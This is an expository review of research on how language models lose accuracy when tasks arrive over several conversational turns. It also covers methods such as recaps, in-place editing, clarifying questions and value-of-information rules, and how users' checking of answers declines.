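In ordinary chats, users often give the model only a few of the facts it needs at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same task either in one message or spread over several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. Spreading the task out lowered scores by 39% on average.

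### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One of the tasks is a school mathematics problem that a language model split into five pieces, which the researchers checked and edited. The first piece always gives the goal, which here is to work out how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours. The fifth piece changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

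GPT-4o mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the task and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation, for example because the tested model has just asked about it. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. After each reply, a program extracts any answer and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the model gets the score of its best attempt. Laban and colleagues note that this gives the model an advantage in conversation, because a model that receives the whole task at once has only one attempt.

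Rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. As a control, the researchers put all the reworded pieces into one message as a list, and models scored 95% as well as they did with the original instructions.

The experiment covered 15 models and about 600 instructions, with ten runs of each. In the six tasks, the models wrote Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools and captions for tables, solved mathematics problems, and summarised about twenty documents. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models.

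| | GPT-4.1: original | All pieces at once | One per turn | Gemini 2.5 Pro: original | All pieces at once | One per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
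| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The 39% is the average of each task's percentage loss. GPT-4.1's average score over the six tasks fell from 76 to 49 points. Weak and strong models lost similar percentages, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason at length.

Long conversations don't always do harm. When the simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated it about as well as when they received it whole. Unlike a new requirement in a programming task, which can change the entire program, a new sentence leaves the earlier translation valid. But in a test on 31 longer instructions, splitting each into just two pieces made both models much less consistent.

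### Best-case ability and unreliability

A model can score lower because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it does them only some of the time. To separate these causes, Laban and colleagues compare the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which is close to the best run's score. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. They average both measures over the instructions.

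Their example has ten instructions, each run ten times and scored 0 or 100.

| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversation, case 1: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation, case 2: nine solved in six or seven runs each, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

In the first case, the model has lost the ability to solve three instructions. In the second, it can still solve all nine, but a user who tries once will often see it fail.

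The measured results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Making the models less random hardly helped in conversation. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the full instruction but stayed at about 30 in conversation, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

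The measures probably exaggerate how much ability survives. On pass-or-fail tasks, an instruction has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether a model solves it in eight runs out of ten or only two, so the model's success rate could fall from 80% to 20% without changing either measure. Still, the result matters to users, because starting a new conversation may work after one has failed.

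### Early guesses and long replies

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. On the Python and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that no snowballs melt. But part of the difference may arise because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a successful first attempt is always in the last turn.

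Models also tended to build on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they still contained code written for earlier assumptions.

Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks. On the Python task, the 20% of conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3, while the 20% with the longest scored 42.5. Longer replies may contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. But a model may also write more when it is already doing badly, and on the tool-command task, the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest.

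Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failures became passes, but 15% of the passes became failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tool commands and fell by 13 on Python, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier program has to write it again. Sticking to a wrong first answer is therefore a cause of failure, but deleting all the earlier replies also removes useful work.

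### What restating the request recovers

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model of earlier information. In the "snowball" version, each user message repeats all the pieces of information revealed so far and adds a new one. In the "recap" version, the conversation runs as usual, and if it fails, a final message tells the model that its answers were wrong and lists all the pieces again. The table shows average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

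| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The snowball recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o, and the recap recovered about half for both. In another test, warning the model in the system prompt that the conversation might start out incomplete raised scores by about 1%.

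By these averages, GPT-4o solved about 43% of the tasks it had failed once it was given the recap. Given the same list in a new conversation, it would have solved at least 78% of them, since it got only 9.1% of all tasks wrong when it received the pieces at once. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation goes wrong to ask the model to gather everything they have told it into one instruction, then start again with that instruction.

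The user has to do most of this work. A program can repeat earlier messages automatically, but that doesn't reveal when the user has mentioned the last requirement or whether the answer is wrong. In the experiment, the recap relied on the answer key for this information, as did some of the self-correction loops described earlier. A real user has to notice the mistake, check that the model's summary is complete and move it to a new chat.

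The simulated user never makes such repairs. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises it for supplying the next piece even when the model has just made a wrong assumption. The paper reports large gains when a second model, called a mediator, rewrites the user's messages to make the intention clear. A real user who objected at once might also lose less than 39%, but would have to put in more effort. But real users also change their minds and forget to mention things, which the simulated user doesn't do.

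### Newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which newer models still lost 33%, down from 39%. They improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. According to the article, the new figure measures the loss against accuracy when the model gets all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the earlier loss is about 36%, so the improvement may be only half as large as it looks.

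Li, Li and colleagues reran the benchmark on five models in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so differences in procedure can matter more than a generation of models. The fairest comparison is within the rerun, where GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given the full instruction but did not have the smallest loss.

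Giving models access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method tested scored lower on average when the question arrived in pieces. Splitting a question also changes what the search finds, so some of the loss happens before the model starts to answer.

### Who repairs real conversations

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 multi-turn coding conversations from two public collections of real chats. A reasoning model judged whether each reply fully followed the user's instruction, and people who checked a fifth of the data agreed with it more than 85% of the time. The replies fully followed 48% of the instructions, and only 24% of the conversations contained no failures.

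Models didn't fully follow 71% of the messages that questioned an earlier reply and 62% of the requests to fix a bug, compared with 46% of requests for information. A user who spots an error may therefore have to report it more than once. However, the 71% is based on only 41 messages, and some of the bugs were probably in the users' own code. The chats were with older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

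In 46 cases, the model failed because it stopped applying an earlier instruction, on average 2.65 turns after the user first made that kind of request. As conversations got longer, satisfaction fell and users spent more of their time correcting errors. Length may not cause failure, though, since people who get what they want early have no reason to continue.

Medical conversations show a similar fall. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. Unlike Laban and colleagues' experiment, this comparison doesn't hold the task constant, so the scores may have fallen because follow-up questions are harder.

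Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology organisations. They classify work with language models by who has to find and correct misunderstandings:

- In **one-shot assistance**, the model produces a summary or a piece of routine code, and the user corrects it afterwards.
- In **weak collaboration**, user and model go back and forth, but the user has to work out what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the model back to the task.
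- In **grounded collaboration**, the system states its assumptions and keeps track of the task, so that misunderstandings are easier to see and the user does less of the repair.

Most of Laban and colleagues' advice to users describes weak collaboration. This kind of collaboration can look like teamwork because the user and the model exchange many messages, even if most of the user's messages are corrections.

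The interviewees reduced this burden by narrowing the task or dividing it into stages, having the model restate its assumptions or the state of the work, and building in ways to undo or challenge a change. These steps are sensible, but 16 interviews can't show how common each kind of collaboration is or how much work the steps save. Having the model restate its assumptions also gives the user more to read.

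### Measuring the user's effort

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, estimate effort from the length of the conversation:

*C* = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

User tokens stand for the effort of writing and agent tokens for the effort of reading, which is usually faster. Productivity compares this cost with the quality of the result:

*P* = *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*)

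Here *Q* is the quality score, and *z* is the number of standard deviations a session is above the average for its task. For example, suppose two users produce equally good travel plans, one standard deviation above average. The first writes 200 tokens and receives 1,600, for a cost of 1,000. The second writes 900 and receives 1,400, for a cost of 1,600. If the average cost is 1,300 with a standard deviation of 300, the first session scores 1 − (−1) = 2 and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0.

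Imai and colleagues applied this to 184 sessions of travel planning, data analysis and literature review, and to 42 in which people made a chart from a dataset. Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference that a success rate would not show. Sessions with more exchange tended to have better literature reviews but worse charts, so a shorter conversation isn't always better. In productive sessions, the agent asked probing questions earlier and the user spent less effort on repair.

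Tokens are a rough measure of effort. A user may spend an hour checking a program and then write "line 12 is wrong", which counts as almost no effort by this formula. Pasting in a long error log counts as a lot but takes a second. With Laban and colleagues' snowball, the user's side of a five-piece conversation contains 15 pieces instead of 5. The token count is the same whether the user types the extra pieces or a program adds them with no work from the user.

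The formula also counts a new requirement the same as a repeated correction, although only the correction is repair. To measure the repair burden, a researcher would have to label the user's messages and, ideally, record the time spent checking. The weight of 0.5 is also a judgement, but Imai and colleagues report similar main findings with other weights and with a simple count of turns.

Asking users how productive they felt is a poor substitute for measuring quality and cost. In Imai and colleagues' data, the ratings didn't reliably match the balance between the two. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster.

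### Editing the faulty passage

Repair would take less effort if the user could correct a reply directly. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which the user edits the wrong passage in the model's last reply and deletes the text that depends on it. The model then continues from the edited text.

Suppose a model writes that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 2 an hour, so he gains 18 an hour and needs three hours and 20 minutes. The user changes the 2 to an 8 and deletes the rest of the sentence. The model continues from the edit, writing that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. With ordinary feedback, the user would explain the mistake in a new message. The wrong reply would stay in the conversation, and the model would write the whole solution again, perhaps changing parts that were right.

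In the main experiments, GPT-5 mini played the user. It had the correct answer to each problem, pointed out the first serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems two small models solved at the start and after the last round of feedback. In the "edited copy" condition, the model received the same corrected text in a new message, with the earlier conversation still in its prompt.

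| | Start | Ordinary feedback | Edited copy | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Hard science (GPQA), Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Hard science (GPQA), Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

In-place feedback did best in every comparison. On the science questions, most of the gain came from putting the correction in the right place. For Qwen on mathematics, all of the gain came from continuing without the earlier conversation. The advantage also held on logic puzzles and programming, and with models of 27 and 70 billion parameters.

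In-place feedback also used fewer tokens. The prompt stays about the same length, whereas with ordinary feedback it grows every round because it contains all the earlier replies. The model also only has to write the text after the correction, which leaves the user less to reread.

These accuracy figures assume a very capable user, because GPT-5 mini is much stronger than the models it corrected and had the answer key. But its edits were often poor. Only 41% of its edits to Gemma's mathematics solutions were appropriate, so a careful expert might get better results.

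Choi, Lee and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written scientific papers to correct summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated in-place feedback above ordinary feedback on all five questions, and the difference was largest for fatigue. They complained that with ordinary feedback the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected and undid changes they had accepted. They gave the highest ratings to a combination of the two, in which they typically reorganised the text through ordinary messages and then edited the details themselves.

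In-place feedback, in which the user edits a model's reply and the model continues from the edited text, makes each repair quicker, but the user still has to find the error and decide what to delete. Participants found it less useful when they didn't know how to fix the problem themselves. Most commercial providers don't currently let users continue a reply this way.

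## Systems that ask the user questions or have the user steer

When a user's requirements arrive in pieces, models make early guesses, some of which an assistant could avoid by asking for the missing details first. Many assistants now ask, and users tend to like it, but people who have answered the assistant's questions also seem to accept more responses that contain mistakes.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this online with 180 people. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

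In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether the participant would rather install it personally or have someone else do it. It then recommends a self-install lock, which matches the participant's preference but takes two weeks to arrive.

Every participant saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, so both groups saw the same errors. The requirements appeared next to the chat, and participants could accept an answer as it was or ask for changes.

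| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Faulty answers whose error the participant named (%) | 38 | 30 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

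The difference in named errors could be chance, and trust in the assistant did not detectably change. Acceptance rose about as much for correct answers as for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept answers in general without making them worse at telling good from bad. Some of this increase is a real benefit, because without questions the assistant chose between the preferences at random. Participants then asked for a different option on 19% of answers, compared with 11% when the assistant had asked.

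The clearest evidence of harm is that participants missed more errors in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked about. Each answer had three parts, and the assistant asked about two. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the error was in one of those two parts and 43% when it was in the remaining part. They also named the error less often when it was in a part with a question (23% against 37%). When the error was in the part without a question, their results were close to those of participants who had answered no questions. So the questions seem to have weakened checking mainly on the topics they covered, although participants read the whole answer faster.

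Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes a topic feel settled, or that people look less closely at text that matches their choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant tailored only the parts it had asked about.

The participants also had nothing personal at stake, and the researchers fixed the number of errors, whereas in real use good questions should prevent some. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. If 20% of answers were faulty without questions, the faulty answers people accepted would make up 7.8% of all answers (0.20 × 0.39). With questions, the faulty share would have to fall to 15% to keep that figure the same.

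### When a question is worth its cost

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing a question's benefit against its cost to principles that Eric Horvitz proposed for user interfaces in 1999. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a rule for language models. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ*ᵧ* P(*y*) *V*(after answer *y*) − *V*(now)

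Here *V* is the expected value of the best action the assistant could take with what it knows, and the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a user wants the morning flight and a 20% chance that the user wants the evening one. Changing a wrong booking costs £50. If the assistant guesses, it books the morning flight, with an expected loss of 0.2 × £50 = £10. Asking the user removes this loss. If the user would pay £2 to avoid reading and answering the question, asking gains £8 on average. If the assistant is instead 80% sure about a seat that costs £5 to change, the expected loss from guessing is only £1, so it should guess.

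This is why a fixed confidence threshold works badly. If each question costs £2, the assistant should ask about the flight whenever its guess has more than a 4% chance of being wrong, but ask about the seat only when that chance is above 40%.

A question can also be informative and still waste the user's effort, if no answer would change the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant asks whether the trip is for work. Two thirds of the time the answer is yes, which raises the chance that the morning flight is the right one to 90%. If the answer is no, the chance falls to 60%. The assistant books the morning flight either way, so its expected loss is still £10.

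Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities themselves, then tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat every simpler method, including confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question in these benchmark tasks, so the results don't show how much a question burdens a real person. The rule also relies on the model's own probabilities, which were often a poor guide to correctness in the debate experiments.

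A wrong guess does less harm if the user can easily correct it. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by weighing a question now against acting and perhaps being corrected later. It completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that chose the most informative question.

These calculations leave out the drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues found. In the flight example, suppose one booking in ten contains some other mistake that costs £50, and that a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as the acceptance rates suggest. That adds 0.1 × 0.13 × £50 = £0.65 to the expected cost of asking. It wouldn't change the decision about the flight, but it would rule out some questions that were barely worth asking.

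### Training a model to look beyond its next reply

Standard training on human ratings rewards each reply separately, which favours answers that look complete over questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program then scores the conversation by how well it met the user's goal, subtracts a penalty for the number of tokens the user had to read and write, and adds another model's rating of how engaging it was. The candidate's reward is its average score over several continuations.

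In one example, the user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but the program also deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model asks about such choices first. The program scored higher than the question on a reward for immediate helpfulness, but lower on the reward that accounted for later turns.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt that encouraged questions. They used GPT-4o mini to simulate the user.

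| | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, word overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs, tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Competition mathematics (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

CollabLLM's reported average gain of 18.5% is relative to the prompted model and amounts to about two to four points per task. Its conversations were also shorter.

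Wu and colleagues then had 201 real people write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, and one participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over." The participants rated their own documents and the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether people checked less. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction and the acceptance of mistakes rose together, which is a reason for caution about these results.

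CollabLLM still asks for clarification too often in some settings. On a set of questions about short texts, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also for 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

### Anticipating the user's reply

An assistant could predict some corrections and make them before the user has to. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this. In each turn, the model can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft. When it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it.

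During training, a larger model plays the user and states how it would have replied to each draft, including the hidden ones, and the assistant learns to predict those replies. A separate reward subtracts a small penalty for effort:

*R* = task score − 0.01 × (0.5 × turns + 0.1 × user's tokens + 0.4 × assistant's tokens)

The task score runs from 0 to 1, and each of the three penalties is measured as a share of a fixed limit. A conversation that used all its turns and half of both token limits would lose 0.0075, or less than one point out of 100. The table gives the task score out of 100, then the average number of replies the user had to write, counting only conversations that needed at least one.

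| | Mathematics | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.6 / 2.2 | 51.1 / 2.6 | 19.1 / 3.9 |
| Without the effort penalty | 82.2 / 2.2 | 54.4 / 3.0 | 19.2 / 5.0 |
| Without learning to predict replies | 77.8 / 2.3 | 47.0 / 2.8 | 18.0 / 4.7 |

Ordinary training with the same reward scored 74.1, 48.9 and 17.9. Learning to predict replies seems to have improved the results and saved the user some work. On writing, the effort penalty saved one reply in five with almost no drop in score. Scores on mathematics and programming were about three points lower with the penalty, but those differences could be due to chance.

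After training, the model almost never asked the user questions in mathematics or programming tasks, but it did so in about a third of its turns in writing tasks, where it had the least information about what the user wanted. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell on all three tasks.

All the users were simulated, and they checked answers unusually well. In the mathematics task, the simulated user had the correct answer, and the conversation continued until the assistant found it or ran out of turns. The real people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the faulty answers they saw. A method that relies on the user to catch the last errors may therefore do much worse in practice than in this test.

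### One person and several agents

A person who supervises several agents has less attention for each one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two programming agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine two discounts. The answers may already be in the project's records. Each agent can search for its answer there, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

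Repeated searching becomes less worthwhile because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they contain it, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two failures, 14%.

Wang and colleagues prove that no rule for ranking questions based on each agent separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. An agent with plenty of other work may also do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the total penalty for delay, searching and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulation assumes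 that the person's answers are always correct and that the system has accurate probabilities of finding an answer in the records.

A person can also steer the agents' plan directly. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people from an industrial research lab a diagram of the plan showing which agent does which step. Participants had to fix any errors in the plan and get the right final answer. They could edit the diagram by hand or ask a model to rewrite the whole plan. One of the system's two versions also let them ask the model to rewrite a selected part or to split or merge steps.

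The extra tools made the work feel easier but did not improve the results. Participants solved 37 of 52 tasks with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the extra tools, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant compared having the model rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because it took little effort but might break parts that already worked.

He and colleagues report that participants often recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results early in the sessions, but later many accepted plausible answers without looking further. The researchers observed this decline in checking but didn't measure its size. They attribute it to fatigue in sessions that lasted from 70 to 171 minutes. They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7 during the sessions, but the first figure is for trust in language models' information in general and the second is for trust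 in the split and merge tools, so they may not measure a rise. Even a real rise wouldn't show that trust caused the decline in checking.

Co-STORM, an older system described in *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), asks even less of the user, who watches several agents discuss a topic and may step in at any time. Agents with different areas of expertise search the web, ask questions and answer them. With experts alone, the discussion tended to repeat itself and get stuck on narrow details, so after two consecutive answers a moderator agent asks about something new. The moderator looks for material the agents have found but not used, preferring text close to the topic but far from the question that led to it.

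In tests with simulated users, removing Co-STORM's moderator lowered the final report's depth score from 3.77 to 3.41 out of 5. Replacing the three experts with one left the score at 3.77, so the moderator's new questions added more depth than the extra experts did. Jiang and colleagues also had 20 people compare Co-STORM with either a search engine or a chatbot with web search. Most preferred Co-STORM and said it took less effort, though some wanted shorter messages and more control. The researchers didn't test whether participants noticed mistakes in what they read.

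### Less effort and less checking

When an assistant saves users time, they may skip the step in which they would have caught an error. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos. A helpful assistant raised their accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and cut their time by up to 25%. When the assistant gave plausible but false answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was right or wrong, so they had little sign that they needed to check.

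Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked with a model that gave some false information. People who kept more of the errors in their final work tended to skip the task description and copy whole passages, while those who kept fewer read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, and people who knew more about the subject may simply have worked more carefully.

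Users who doubt a model's output often accept it anyway. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants asked the model a follow-up question about a false claim and then used the claim. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who later said they had suspected a problem without identifying it had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing.

Making checking faster reduces the user's effort without removing the check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers about a document were true. Showing them either relevant passages from the document or a model's explanation made them faster without lowering their accuracy. But the explanation made people rely more on the AI, while the passages made them rely on it less. Readers given the passages don't have to search for evidence, but they still judge the answer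 themselves.

Less effort may also affect what people can do later without help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people finished a game of Othello with an assistant that knew the best next move, then finished two similar games alone. People who asked for the move more often did better in the assisted game (a correlation of 0.38) but worse in the later ones (−0.22). Those who explained their own thinking more often did no better with the assistant, but did better alone (0.36).

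The researchers didn't assign people to either style, so players who were more interested in the game may have both explained more and learned more. Using the assistant did no detectable harm overall. In the games played alone, these participants finished with about as many pieces as a comparison group of 100 people who had never had an assistant.

### Effort that only the user can supply

In the smart lock example, the user faces two different demands. Only the customer knows whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone else do it, so even a perfect assistant would have to ask or guess. But the one-week deadline was in the request and the delivery time was in the assistant's sources, so a customer who has to notice the conflict is making up for the assistant's mistake.

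In Zeng and colleagues' design, the assistant should predict and fix complaints that follow from what the user has already said, but ask when only the user has the information, because a prediction would then be a guess. Wang and colleagues' agents similarly search the records before taking up a person's attention, if the search is likely to succeed.

The line between useful and wasted user effort isn't always clear, because people don't always know their preferences in advance. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Answering a question that does this takes effort, but unlike repeating an instruction the model forgot, it helps users work out what they want.

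Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system should check its answers most strictly on the topics it has asked the user about, since users check those least closely. It could also ask the user to compare the finished plan with the original requirements. They tested neither idea, and the second would require some of the effort that the questions had saved the user. Automatic checks are probably most useful for errors that people rarely find. In the researchers' pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a claim that contradicted the assistant's sources.
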